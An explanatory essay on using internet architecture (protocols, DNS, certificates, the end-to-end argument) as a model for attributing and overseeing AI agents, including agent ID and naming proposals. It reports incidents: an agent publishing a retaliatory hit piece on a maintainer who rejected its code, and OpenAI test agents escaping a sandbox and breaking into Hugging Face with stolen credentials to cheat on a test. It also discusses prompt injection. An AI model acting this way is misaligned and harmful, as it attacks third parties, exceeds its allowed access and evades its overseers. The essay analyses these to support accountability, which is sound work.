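# Internet architecture as a model for governing AI agents: attribution, interaction protocols and reversible actions

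## How the internet is built, and what an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions, such as buying goods, changing files or making phone calls, in open-ended environments. Much of this work happens over the internet, where an agent deals with websites, businesses and other agents whose owners did not help build it. Several researchers and standards bodies propose governing agents partly through shared technical systems outside the agents, similar to the internet's, such as identifiers, certificates, message formats and rules for access to websites. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls such systems agent infrastructure. Many of them are protocols, which are shared rules for the format and order of messages between systems.

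The internet's protocols let computers of different makes exchange data. The new agent protocols serve a similar purpose, letting agents work with tools, users and other agents in a common format. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) draw this comparison in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, but they call it imperfect because public money paid for the internet's protocols over decades, while companies have built the agent protocols in months.

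### Agents, instances, principals and counterparties

A traveller in Dublin might ask an agent to book a trip to Lisbon in the second week of May, with a hotel near the conference centre, for no more than 900 euros. The agent would search airline sites, compare fares, fill in the forms and pay. A chatbot would deal only with the traveller, but the agent also acts on the airline's site. Unlike ordinary software, it can work from incomplete instructions. The traveller didn't say whether a six o'clock departure would be acceptable, so the agent has to decide how to handle that.

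An agent of this kind is a machine-learning model, today usually a language model, together with software that gives it memory and access to tools. A tool might be a weather service or a payment system that the agent calls through an API, an interface that lets one program request data or an action from another.

Thousands of other people may be using the same product that morning. Each has a separate agent instance, which is one running copy of the agent with its own user, tools, memory and history. Chan and colleagues compare instances to the processes of an operating system, where opening the same program twice creates two processes with different numbers. The boundary between instances is logical, since one piece of hardware may run many of them at once. Distinguishing instances matters because those of the same model can behave differently and may deserve different treatment. For example,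 the Dublin traveller's instance has access to a credit card, while another may only have permission to search.

The traveller is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. On a business trip, the principal may be the traveller's employer, and a manager who reviews the booking could also bear some responsibility. The agent is not a legal person. A counterparty is anyone or anything that deals with the agent, such as the airline's website, the hotel, or another agent that answers enquiries for the hotel.

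### One web request, step by step

When the agent submits the booking form, its software does roughly what a browser does for a human customer. The form crosses several separately run networks in packets, which are small blocks of data. Each packet has a header containing the IP addresses of the sender and the destination. An IP address is a number that identifies a point of attachment to the internet. In the older, still common version of IP, addresses are 32 bits long and written as four numbers, such as 192.0.2.10.

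The agent starts with the airline's name on the web and needs its address. *Internet Protocol* (Postel, 1981) distinguishes a name, which identifies what one is looking for, from an address, which indicates where it is, and a route, which indicates how to get there. The Domain Name System (DNS), described in *Domain Names* (Mockapetris, 1987), turns names into addresses. A program called a resolver sends the name to a name server, which holds full information about one part of the tree of names and pointers to servers for other parts. The server either answers or refers the resolver to another server, and this repeats until one supplies the address. Resolvers and servers may keep copies of an answer for a period that its source sets. Because the name need not contain the address, the airline can move its website to other machines without changing its name.

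The networks have worked out the routes before the agent sends anything, using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network sends its neighbours a list of the blocks of addresses it can reach and the other networks on the path to each. A network that receives a route can check the path and discard the route if it runs in a circle, then choose among the remaining routes by its own policies. Rekhter (2006) explains in *BGP-4* that the routing information in BGP assumes that routers, the machines that pass packets along, forward each packet by its destination address alone.

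The packets then travel independently. Two halves of the same form may take different paths, arrive in the wrong order or fail to arrive. The Internet Protocol (IP), which governs this step, has no acknowledgements or retransmission. Its checksum, a number used to detect accidental changes, covers only the header, not the contents. IP does limit how long a packet can travel. Each router lowers a counter in the header by at least one and discards the packet if the counter reaches zero.

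The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs at the two ends of the connection, on the agent's machine and the airline's server, and puts the data back in order. It numbers the bytes so that the receiver can sort them, and resends any that are missing. Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, the 2022 edition of the standard, describes the result as a reliable, in-order stream of bytes for the programs at each end.

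The two machines then set up Transport Layer Security (TLS) over this stream. They agree on secret keys, and the server presents a certificate, which is a statement signed by a trusted issuer that ties a key to the airline's name. The server also proves that it holds that key. From then on, nobody along the path can read the form or alter it unnoticed. Usually only the server proves who it is, so the airline learns nothing from TLS about the agent or the traveller.

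The Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) carries the request itself, which includes a word for the kind of action, the page it concerns, and the contents of the form, such as the passenger's name, the date and the card number. The server replies with a code for success or failure and a new page. HTTPS is HTTP sent inside TLS. The newest version of HTTP uses a transport called QUIC in place of TCP, but the protocols still divide the work in much the same way.

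Engineers call this arrangement layering. Each part does its job without information about the rest. DNS supplies an address regardless of what the asker will send there, BGP and IP move packets regardless of the conversation they belong to, TCP delivers bytes regardless of their route or meaning, TLS protects those bytes whatever they contain, and HTTP carries the booking however many packets it takes. Layering lets engineers replace one part without changing the others. It also means that the airline can receive a valid request but can't reliably tell whether a person or an agent filled in the form, or for whom.

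### The end-to-end argument

Designers of a layered network still have to decide which layer should do each job. In 1984, Saltzer, Reed and Clark proposed a test for this in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. They argued that some functions can be performed completely and correctly only with information available to the applications at the two ends of a communication system. The network cannot provide such a function by itself, though a partial version inside the network may improve performance.

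Their main example is a program that moves a file from the disk of computer A to the disk of computer B. The program reads the file on A and hands it over for transmission, the network carries the packets, and a second part of the program writes the file to disk on B. Damage can enter at any point:

- The disk on A may return wrong data.
- Software on either machine may garble the file while copying it.
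- A processor or its memory may suffer a momentary fault.
- The network may drop, change or duplicate a packet.
- Either machine may crash half-way.

One remedy is to reinforce every step. Saltzer and colleagues considered this wasteful, and it would also require every program involved to be correct, including those that the author of the file transfer did not write. They preferred a single check at the end. A stores the file with a checksum of its full contents. After the transfer, B reads the file back from its disk, recomputes the checksum and sends the result to A. If the two checksums match, the transfer is complete. Otherwise, the program tries again. A network that guaranteed perfect delivery would remove only the fourth threat on the list. The program would still need the final check for the others, and with that check in place, a better network only reduces the number of retries.

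A fault at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had recently shown the danger of relying on checks along the way. The network there verified a checksum each time a packet passed from one gateway (an early term for a router) to the next, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway began swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million, and over time it corrupted operating system source files that people repeatedly sent through it. The owners had to repair the files by hand from old listings.

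The argument allows checks inside the network to improve speed. Suppose a network loses one packet in a hundred, and a program checks only the whole file. If losses are independent, a file of *n* packets arrives intact with probability 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. That is about 37% for 100 packets but roughly one in 23,000 for 1,000 packets, so the method is useless for large files unless something repairs losses earlier. These repairs need not be perfect, because the final check still guarantees correctness.

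Saltzer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to encryption and to acknowledgements. If the network encrypts the data, the application has to trust the network with the keys, the data is unencrypted between the network and the application, and the application must still verify that the message is authentic. The ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network from which the internet grew, returned an acknowledgement whenever it delivered a message to the destination computer. Applications had little use for it, because they needed the receiving program to report whether it had acted on the message. In the Lisbon booking, a TCP acknowledgement shows that the airline's machine received some bytes, but only the airline's booking program can confirm the seat.

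The argument then depends on identifying the ends correctly, which takes care, according to the 1984 paper. Two people on a live call tolerate a brief gap better than a delay, since the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. Someone playing back a recorded message can't ask, so accuracy matters more than a short wait. An AI agent also makes it harder to identify the end point. If the agent is the end point, the job is complete when the airline confirms the booking. If the traveller is the end point, someone must also check that the dates, price and hotel are the ones the traveller wanted, which the airline can't do. In the paper's own air travel example, a reservation agent keeps trying through crashes and delays until the system confirms or refuses the seat, but that agent was a human clerk whose judgement the design could rely on.

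### Survivability first, accountability last

The internet's designers had a further reason to put so much at the ends. Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, set out what the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funded the work, wanted from it. The overriding aim was to connect networks that already existed, at first the ARPANET and a packet radio network. Beneath it stood seven goals, in order of importance:

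1. Communication continues despite the loss of networks or gateways.
2. The internet supports several types of communication service.
3. It accommodates a variety of networks.
4. It permits distributed management of its resources.
5. It is cost effective.
6. A host, meaning a computer that uses the network, can join with little effort.
7. The resources used are accountable.

Clark wrote that a different order of goals would have produced an entirely different architecture. The second goal, for instance, led the designers to split what had been one protocol into TCP and IP, so that live speech could use plain packets and avoid the delays of reliable delivery. Survivability came first and accountability last because the network was for military use, and in wartime keeping detailed accounts of resources matters less than getting them into operation. Clark added that an architecture mainly for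 commerce would reverse those two positions.

Accountability here means keeping accounts of who uses how much of the network, not holding somebody responsible for harm. Both tasks require a way to establish whose traffic it is, and the architecture offered little help with that. In a 2013 commentary on the original paper, Clark observed that accounting is hard when the network keeps no record of conversations and doesn't define an "accountable entity". The proposals to tie an agent's actions to a person or company therefore require something that the internet's designers ranked last and mostly left undone.

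The internet's designers ranked surviving failures first among their goals, and this made accountability harder to add later. They stored the state of each conversation, such as which packets had arrived, in the hosts and not in the gateways. Any number of gateways can therefore fail without the conversation losing its state. Clark calls this fate-sharing, because the state is lost only if the host that holds it fails too, in which case it no longer matters. The network must then depend on the hosts to behave correctly. Clark concedes in his commentary that the architecture had no approach to hosts that misbehave, since gateways without any record of a conversation have few means to check or discipline them.

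The word "security" does not appear in the 1988 list, but security came first among the requirements Clark drew up for a new architecture around 2008. Most early users belonged to a small academic community and trusted one another. TCP/IP had no way to verify a packet's source address, so an attacker could pose as a trusted machine. In November 1988, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, a graduate student's self-replicating program disabled more than 6,000 computers on the network.

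## The case for infrastructure outside the agent

Much like a computer on the early internet, the airline that receives the Dublin traveller's booking can tell that the message arrived whole, but not who is behind it. The developer may have trained the agent carefully, which helps the airline a little because a well-trained agent makes fewer mistakes. But the airline didn't see the training, and couldn't use it to identify whom to pursue if the payment turned out to be fraudulent.

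Chan and colleagues start from this gap. Much research on AI safety changes the AI system itself, for example through fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), better instructions or filtered training data. They call these measures system-level interventions. Agent infrastructure, by contrast, works from outside the agent. An agent's memory and the cloud computers that run it don't count, since they only make the agent work. The infrastructure may be new or may extend an existing system such as a website login, and it may serve a single company or the whole internet. The argument for it has three steps:

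1. Training an agent well does not assure a counterparty that someone will answer for what the agent does.
2. Protocols and systems outside the agent can give that assurance.
3. The internet shows that shared protocols can both enable trade and contain harm, as HTTPS did for online shopping.

Chan and colleagues compare agents to drivers. Driver training is a system-level intervention, while traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras are infrastructure. A town needs both, because traffic lights are little use to drivers who can't brake, and even good drivers need a rule for who goes first at a junction. The comparison also shows how much infrastructure can depend on attribution. A speed camera can't stop a car, but it deters speeding because authorities can look up the number plate in a register and fine a person, whereas most agents have no equivalent identifier.

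### Three functions

Chan and colleagues divide agent infrastructure by function. Attribution links actions and properties to particular agents, users or other actors. Interaction covers how agents deal with counterparties, and response covers detecting and remedying harmful actions.

| Function | Infrastructure | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Link an agent or its actions to a legal person, who need not be public |
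| Attribution | Certification | Let an issuer vouch for facts about an agent, such as which tools it can use, and withdraw the claim later |
| Attribution | Agent IDs | Give each agent instance a unique identifier that can carry certificates and other information |
| Interaction | Agent channels | Keep agents' traffic to a service apart from other traffic |
| Interaction | Oversight layers | Let a user or another overseer intervene in an agent's actions |
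| Interaction | Inter-agent communication | Provide rules and systems for messages between agents |
| Interaction | Commitment devices | Enforce promises between agents |
| Response | Incident reporting | Collect and act on reports of harmful events, including reports from agents |
| Response | Rollbacks | Void or undo an agent's actions |

An oversight layer has a monitor that detects when an agent needs outside help and an interface through which an overseer can supply information or reject an action. The overseer might be the user, a manager or a trusted automated system. But people tend to ignore warnings that come too often, and a company that earns money from purchases or advertising may hesitate to let users restrict either.

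People already use commitment devices. In escrow, a third party holds the money until both sides have done their part. A crowdfunding site can collect pledges that become binding only if enough people join. Agents could use the same services. They could also use smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a shared ledger) that pay out when set conditions are met. Smart contracts work poorly when a condition depends on the physical world, such as the state of a building, unless the program has a reliable source for that information.

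Incident reporting matters because a developer sees only some of the effects of its agents. If one agent passes a malicious prompt to another, the company running the first may never learn what the second did. When people run agents on their own machines, there may be no company able to monitor them, so reports from counterparties could provide the missing information. However, agents can easily write convincing false reports, which could overwhelm investigators.

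To show how the parts work together, Chan and colleagues imagine a company in which agents do or assist with most of the work, including operations, research and legal tasks. Human managers use oversight layers to check that the agents aren't malfunctioning. The agents use a common protocol to coordinate with other companies' agents, and commitment devices to make binding promises, much as companies sign contracts. Each agent has at least one human who can answer for it, and customers or a mediator can identify that person. If an agent makes a mistake in setting pay or managing internal data, a rollback reverses the change.

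The company could build the review and rollback tools by itself, but not the accountability, because a customer has to be able to recognise and check the link between the agent and a person.

### What training leaves open

The first step of the argument holds almost by definition. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to do something illegal. Training may make the agent refuse, but it doesn't ensure that the user will face the consequences if the agent complies.

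How much accountability matters depends on the transaction. Someone who receives code from a software agent can test it, and may not care who sent it. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) point out that people show identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. (Hadfield also co-wrote the 2025 paper.) Accountability matters most when one party can't check what it is getting beforehand and may discover a loss only later.

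Better testing would not remove the need for infrastructure outside the agent. In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, Tang and Saadé (2026) argue that high scores on capability tests don't establish trust, and that evaluators need to observe agents over time and in realistic settings. An airline could use such testing to learn how often a certain agent makes faulty bookings, but it would still need someone to pay for any faulty booking it received.

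A 2026 incident shows what happens when nobody can say whose agent has done damage. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected code submitted by an agent named MJ Rathbun. The agent searched his past contributions and published a post accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, it kept working on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, while nobody claimed responsibility. Shambaugh's own account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes an agent "of unknown ownership" and links to a later post on how the operator came forward.

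The other incident was a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had analyzed the attack but didn't yet know who was behind it. It learned the following week that the agents were OpenAI's, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026). They had escaped from an isolated test environment and gone looking for information that would let them cheat on the test. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* later reported evidence from an independent researcher that the agents had been probing the site since May. It also reported that OpenAI had acknowledged some other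 incidents only after third parties made them public.

OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards, so the break-in is poor evidence of how well-trained agents behave. It is better evidence that victims can struggle to trace an attack, since Hugging Face could not identify the source on its own despite having skilled staff and detailed records.

### What outside systems can assure

Websites can already attribute actions through user accounts, but Tang and Saadé explain why accounts fit agents badly. An agent may log in once and then take thousands of actions across several services and for more than one principal. An account may also lead only to a pseudonym. For example, Shambaugh could not identify MJ Rathbun's operator from the name it used on GitHub.

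Identity binding, which links an agent to the verified identity of a person or company, would close part of this gap. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private until a counterparty had good reason to ask for it. Internet service providers already play a similar role when they give investigators information about a customer.

But knowing who stands behind an agent doesn't make the agent safe to deal with. Even an honest company's agent may be vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text placed in what an agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to phishing, which exploits the person reading the email rather than the email protocol. But they note that people's weakness for scams changes little over the years, while developers replace the models inside agents every few months. Each new model may bring new weaknesses or remove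 old ones, so it is harder to predict how much risk will remain once the protocols are secure. They conclude that checks on identity and permission are essential for agents but unlikely to be enough.

The second step of the argument therefore holds for accountability but only partly for safety. Chan and colleagues don't claim more than this, since they expect infrastructure and system-level work to complement each other. A certification system could also encourage better training. If other agents received a warning before dealing with an agent that lacked certain safeguards, its developer would have a commercial reason to add those safeguards.

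### Malicious users will not opt in

A scammer has no reason to register an agent. Hadfield and colleagues also raise the possibility of AI systems that have no human principal and run on poorly monitored machines. An identification scheme could therefore miss the people and systems it was meant to catch, even if it recorded everyone else.

Counterparties can refuse to deal with agents that don't identify themselves. Chan, in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, suggests that online platforms could block such agents with the tools they already have against bots. Hadfield and colleagues would let each counterparty choose whether to ignore identity, check only that an identifier exists, or ask for details of the agent's authority before a large transfer.

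This answer gets stronger as more honest users give their agents IDs. Suppose one agent in a hundred is malicious and no malicious agent carries an ID. If 10% of honest agents carry one, about 1% of the agents without an ID are malicious, so a shop that blocks them all turns away about ninety honest customers for each malicious agent. If 90% of honest agents carry IDs, about 9% of the agents without one are malicious. At 99%, roughly half are, and blocking becomes easy to justify. So while few agents have IDs, a business that refuses the rest loses a lot of trade and prevents little harm.

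The answer also assumes that a website can tell an agent from a person. Otherwise a malicious agent can pose as a human customer. Chan is unsure how long anti-bot tools will keep working, because some of them rely on confusing agents, and developers are trying to make agents harder to confuse. An agent could also use a stolen identity. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials, and an ID that relied on those credentials alone could have pointed to the wrong party. Hadfield and colleagues also warn that an agent refused access to ordinary payment systems could turn to cryptocurrencies, which have less oversight and no way to reverse a payment.

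Chan and colleagues give a different reply for the early period, which is that some infrastructure is useful even if hardly anyone else adopts it. A user with an oversight layer can stop a hijacked agent before it empties a bank account, and a company that can roll back its own files can repair the damage from an attack even if the attacker never registered for an agent ID. An agent ID, by contrast, is no use until counterparties recognise it, and a communication protocol needs a second party. Chan and colleagues suggest that organisations with few resources might concentrate on tools that are useful without wide adoption, though they take no position on overall priorities.

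This reply is sound, but it covers a narrower range of harms. A rollback protects people only where they, or a service they use, control the system that the agent changed. It can't undo a physical injury. Shambaugh could have asked a host to take the post down, but couldn't have made readers forget it. If reversal is too easy, users may also supervise their agents less closely.

### What HTTPS shows

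The third step of the argument relies on the history of online shopping. In the mid-1990s the browser company Netscape developed the Secure Sockets Layer, the forerunner of TLS, mainly to protect web traffic, which plain HTTP sends unencrypted. According to Chan and colleagues, secure payments over HTTPS enabled an online market worth trillions of dollars. They also see HTTPS as a way to contain harm, because browsers now warn users about sites without it.

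That market depended on card companies and the law as well as HTTPS. Payment card industry rules required shops to use the protocol, as Bucknall and colleagues note, and US law lets cardholders dispute fraudulent charges. Shoppers relied on these protections because a certificate shows that the site is the one named in the address bar, but not that the shop will send the goods. HTTPS is therefore good evidence that a protocol can support trust between strangers, provided that institutions back it. The evidence on containing harm is weaker, since much of the web remained unencrypted for two decades and sites moved over in large numbers only after outside pressure and free tools arrived.

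A deeper difficulty with using the internet as a model for accountability is that its designers ranked accountability last among their goals. Chan and colleagues list TCP, BGP and HTTPS as infrastructure on which the internet relies, but only HTTPS resembles what they want for agents. They later use BGP as a warning, because it lets any network announce a route that it doesn't have. In 2008, a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally took it down around the world.

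The case for infrastructure outside the agent still holds if the model is the internet's later additions rather than its original architecture. Because the internet is layered, engineers could add HTTPS at the two ends of a connection without changing the routers in between. Agent infrastructure could grow in the same way. Chan and colleagues expect much of it to extend existing internet protocols, and A2A, a protocol that agents from different makers use to find and message each other, already sends its messages over HTTP. The internet's history also gives developers of agent protocols a reason to build in security early. Bucknall and colleagues argue that adding it gets more expensive as more people come to depend on the insecure version.

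### Who is liable

Even if an agent's ID leads to a company, a court must still decide whether that company, the user who gave the instruction or the developer of the model should pay. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI said that its models were responsible, but experts disagreed about what this meant. The Korea Times quoted Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who said that switching off safeguards was a human decision and that talk of an AI acting on its own deflects some criticism from the company. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, placed more emphasis on how little human direction the attack had needed.

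Chan and colleagues accept that tools for identity binding do not settle how to divide liability. They describe agent infrastructure as a platform for policies and norms, which others must supply. The infrastructure can still provide evidence. For example, an oversight layer may have recorded that a user approved a harmful action, and identity binding may help to show that an agent signed a contract for a particular principal.

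Opinions differ on how well courts could use that evidence under existing law. Hadfield and colleagues think courts can hold people and companies accountable for agents under existing tort and property law, without making agents legal persons. Tang and Saadé find that agency, product liability and contract law give only partial guidance when an agent with delegated authority does something nobody specified. On either view, a claimant needs a defendant, and infrastructure can help find one.

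### How alike the two kinds of protocol are

Bucknall and colleagues compare internet protocols with agent protocols. Both connect different kinds of systems, as MCP (Model Context Protocol) does for agents and their tools, and both become more valuable with each new adopter. In both cases, a central body approves the specification, outsiders can propose changes, and developers can depart from it. Whoever writes the specification therefore has considerable power without any legal authority.

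Internet and agent protocols differ mostly in who paid for them and how fast they spread. The publicly funded internet took about two decades to connect as many machines as MCP had tool servers within 15 months. Companies are behind nearly all the agent protocols now in use and may see them as commercial assets.

Chan expects companies to build tools that help users control agents and help agents deal with websites, because customers will want both. Customers are less likely to choose an agent for its effect on everyone else. If many businesses used the same agent to manage their stock, one prompt injection on a supplier's website could hijack all their agents at once. Shared monitoring or an emergency brake would reduce that risk, but no single company has a strong reason to pay for it. In finance, US regulators standardised circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast,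 only after the 1987 crash.

Bucknall and colleagues still find the comparison informative, which is reasonable for protocols in general. It doesn't settle whether any particular mechanism will work for agents. HTTPS, for example, suits shops partly because a shop keeps the same name for years, so a certificate can tie a key to that name. An agent instance may exist for less than a second, and its operator can copy it. Deciding whether to borrow an internet mechanism for agents therefore means asking three questions about it:

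1. What problem did it solve on the internet?
2. Which feature made it work there?
3. Do agents have that feature?

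## Naming and identifying an agent

DNS already keeps a website's name separate from its address. Agents call for two more distinctions, since a counterparty may want to know which of many running copies it is dealing with and who answers for that copy. People use the word "address" loosely for all four things:

- An address is where something is at the moment. The machine that runs the Lisbon hotel's enquiries agent might be at 192.0.2.10.
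- A name is what others call it, such as enquiries.hotel.example.
- An identifier shows which one it is. If the hotel runs forty copies of the agent behind that name, each needs its own identifier before anyone can say which copy quoted the wrong price.
- An identity is who it is in law. An agent has none of its own, so this can only be the person or company that answers for it, here the hotel's owner.

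Engineers also use "agent identity" to mean an identifier together with the keys that prove it, as do most of the proposals below. Identifying agents was a recurring theme at a recent San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that maintains most internet protocols. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), a response to that meeting, asks why anyone wants to identify agents. The purpose affects the design, because a website that limits traffic needs different information from an investigator who traces a leak.

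### Why an IP address is not enough

An IP address changes too often to identify an agent, and too many agents can share it. *Upgrade or Switch* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) explains that cloud and mobile networks frequently reassign addresses. Many devices that use IPv6, the newer version of IP, change part of their address every few hours or days for privacy. Mobile providers often put many customers behind a single address from the older version, IPv4, and one cloud machine may run thousands of agents.

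Giving every agent its own permanent IP address would not work well either. IPv4, the older version of IP, has only about 4.3 billion addresses. Each leases for around 40 cents a month, so addresses for a trillion agents would cost $400 billion a month even if enough existed.

IPv6 has enough addresses to give every agent a permanent one, but routers would need a separate route for each. The global BGP table holds about a million entries, and adding a billion agents would make it about a thousand times larger. (Raskar and colleagues mistakenly write a million times.) Networks avoid this problem by announcing whole blocks of addresses. An agent can have its own address within a block, but it needs a new one when it moves to another network. A permanent address also wouldn't prove who owns the agent or what code it runs.

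### Six roles behind one request

*Architectural Requirements for Supporting AI Agents on the Internet* (Park and Siddique, 2026) lists six roles that a protocol must not assume belong to the same party. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expires after six months unless renewed. The table applies the roles to the Dublin traveller's booking, assuming a travel company runs the agent.

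| Role | Meaning | In the booking |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | The point on the network where a connection ends | The cloud server that sends the form |
| Agent service | A service that accepts or performs tasks | The travel company's booking service |
| Agent instance | One running copy of the software | The copy working on this trip |
| Agent operator | Whoever deploys or runs the agent | The travel company |
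| Credential holder | The component that controls the key or password | A program that stores the traveller's airline login |
| Delegating principal | Whoever granted the authority to act | The traveller |

A protocol may tie two of these roles together if it does so explicitly and others can check the link. Confusing the roles is already a practical problem. *Back to the Future*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people commonly give their own passwords to agents. The airline then sees a valid login and has no reason to think anyone but the traveller is using it. Park and Siddique add that a valid credential does not show that the agent's software is intact, or that the request is what the principal wanted.

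An agent ID, as Chan and colleagues define it, identifies only the instance. It can also carry information about the other five roles, but that information has to come from elsewhere.

### The Agent Name Service, step by step

Several proposals use DNS to supply part of that information. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, an Internet-Draft by Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), describes one of the most detailed. Courtney works for GoDaddy, which sells domain names. The draft opens with a payment agent that is told to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent and must decide whether the agent at the other end belongs to the supplier.

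ANS names combine a version number with a domain name. Version 1.5.0 of the Lisbon hotel's agent would be ans://v1.5.0.enquiries.hotel.example. Registration has five steps:

1. **Request.** The company that hosts the agent sends a registration authority the domain name, the version number, at least one web address where the agent takes requests, and a public key. The matching private key stays with the host.
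2. **Domain check.** The registration authority gives the host a value to publish in the domain's DNS records or on its website, which only someone who controls the domain can do.
3. **Certificates.** The host receives two. A server certificate from a public issuer ties a key to the domain, as for any HTTPS site, while an identity certificate from a private issuer ties a key to the full name, including the version. Industry rules bar public issuers from putting names of this kind in website certificates.
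4. **Log entry.** The registration authority signs a record of the registration and sends it to a transparency log, a ledger that accepts new entries but lets others detect any change to old ones.
5. **DNS records.** The host publishes records under the domain. They state the version and the protocol the agent uses, such as A2A, and point to a description of the agent and to its log entry. Another record holds a fingerprint of the server certificate.

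GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* describes a live service that reverses the last two steps, so the DNS records are in place before the agent becomes active.

Suppose the traveller's agent needs to ask the hotel about late check-in. It looks up the ANS records for the hotel's domain, ignores any for protocols it can't use, picks the highest version and fetches the description. It can then verify the hotel's agent at one of three levels. At Bronze, it checks the server certificate as a browser would. At Silver, it also compares the certificate with the fingerprint in DNS, which works only if the domain's owner signs its DNS records. At Gold, it also checks the log. The level depends on what the caller verified, so two callers may reach different levels with the same agent.

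The log check uses hashes, which are short numbers computed from data so that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same result. The log's operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this level by level until a single root hash remains. The operator signs this root, which would change if an old entry were changed. To prove that the hotel's entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the caller recomputes the root. For a log of *n* entries this takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* hashes, so a billion entries need about 30, or less than a kilobyte.

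This protection fails if the registration authority and the log's operator collude, and one company may run both. Courtney and colleagues suggest publishing the root hash on an independent public ledger, which would make the log harder to rewrite.

The basic registration does not solve the $50,000 problem, because it establishes only who controls a domain. An impostor who controls a look-alike domain could register it and pass all three levels of verification. Proof of the company behind the domain, such as a Legal Entity Identifier (a standard code for organisations), is optional. ANS is more useful if the payment agent already knows the supplier's domain, or if another service warns the agent that the name is new. The draft leaves judgements about reputation to such services, which can read the log.

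An ANS name refers to a version of some software at a domain, so it also doesn't identify an agent instance. All forty copies of the hotel's agent could share one name.

### DNS-AID and DNSid

DNS for AI Discovery (DNS-AID) does less than ANS. It aims to "solve a small part of the discovery and identity problem space", according to slides from a workshop of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Its names put the agent and the protocol before the owner's domain (ITU, 2026), so the hotel's agent might be at \_enquiries.\_a2a.\_agents.hotel.example. Courtney and colleagues describe the two schemes as complementary because DNS-AID supplies the address to connect to and ANS supplies evidence for trusting what is there. A domain owner can publish both sets of records.

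DNSid focuses on identifying who is responsible for an agent, even after the agent no longer exists. Identity Digital, which runs domain registries, develops DNSid and markets it as a birth certificate for agents. Domain Name Wire (2026) reported in July that Vint Cerf, who co-designed TCP/IP, had joined the project's advisory board.

*DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026) gives the example of an agent that signs a financial report and then shuts down. Months later, an auditor needs to know which company was responsible and which key was valid at the time. The auditor can't find this in DNS, because it holds only current records and the domain may have changed hands.

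A DNSid record names the domain of the accountable person or company and is signed with that party's key. It also points to the agent's key, a status page and an entry in a permanent log. The first log entry must be signed with both keys, so a company can't attach itself to somebody else's agent with only its own signature. If the owner later replaces the agent's DNSid, the new one has no history, which a counterparty can treat as a reason for caution.

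In this scheme, responsibility always ends with whoever registered the accountable domain, never with another agent. But finding out who that is may require help from the registrar or a court. If a platform hosts agents for its users, the platform is the accountable party, and only its internal records show which user was involved. So DNSid would lead the airline to the travel company but not to the Dublin traveller.

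GoDaddy and Identity Digital both earn money from domain names, so they have a commercial interest in building agent identity on DNS. Ihsanullah writes that the accountability and privacy benefits are strongest when each agent has its own registered domain, which someone would have to pay for. The proposals also have support from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. It has taken on DNS-AID, and in June 2026 it announced plans to launch ANS as an open standard (Linux Foundation, 2026).

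### Extending existing systems or replacing them

Supporters of these schemes argue that DNS already works at global scale and that nearly every networked device can use it. Raskar and colleagues at Project NANDA doubt that this will be enough. They point out that DNS and certificates developed around people browsing websites. The internet has about 5.56 billion users, and they expect it may soon have trillions of agents, many of which will appear, move and vanish within seconds.

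Their main figures concern delay. A change to a DNS record can reach large providers in seconds, but some internet providers keep old copies for 24 to 48 hours. Word that an issuer has revoked a certificate takes minutes or longer to spread. Raskar and colleagues think that agents will need to find each other, and lose their permissions, within milliseconds. They compare two ways to get there:

| | Upgrade | Switch |
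|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | IPv6 addresses and DNS names | New identifiers that don't depend on location |
| Finding an agent | DNS records that also describe abilities | A new index, searchable by ability |
| Speed of updates | Under a second worldwide | Milliseconds |
| Time to deploy | 12–18 months | 3–5 years |

Under the second approach, a travel agent could search the index for any agent that translates English into Spanish, and get a ranked list with cryptographic proof of ability. A record called AgentFacts would link each agent's identifier to its abilities, the limits on its use and evidence about the software it is running. Raskar and colleagues lean towards combining central registries for agents that need a high degree of trust with looser networks for the rest, and adding bridges that let an agent cross between them in under 50 milliseconds.

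The delay figures count against DNS mainly if every instance must have its own DNS name. Delay matters only when a record changes, and if the hotel gives its enquiries service one DNS name, it can start and stop thousands of copies behind that name without changing the record. The 24 to 48 hours is also a worst case, caused by providers that ignore the time limits set by the record's owner. Raskar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured whether agents need answers in 5, 50 or 500 milliseconds.

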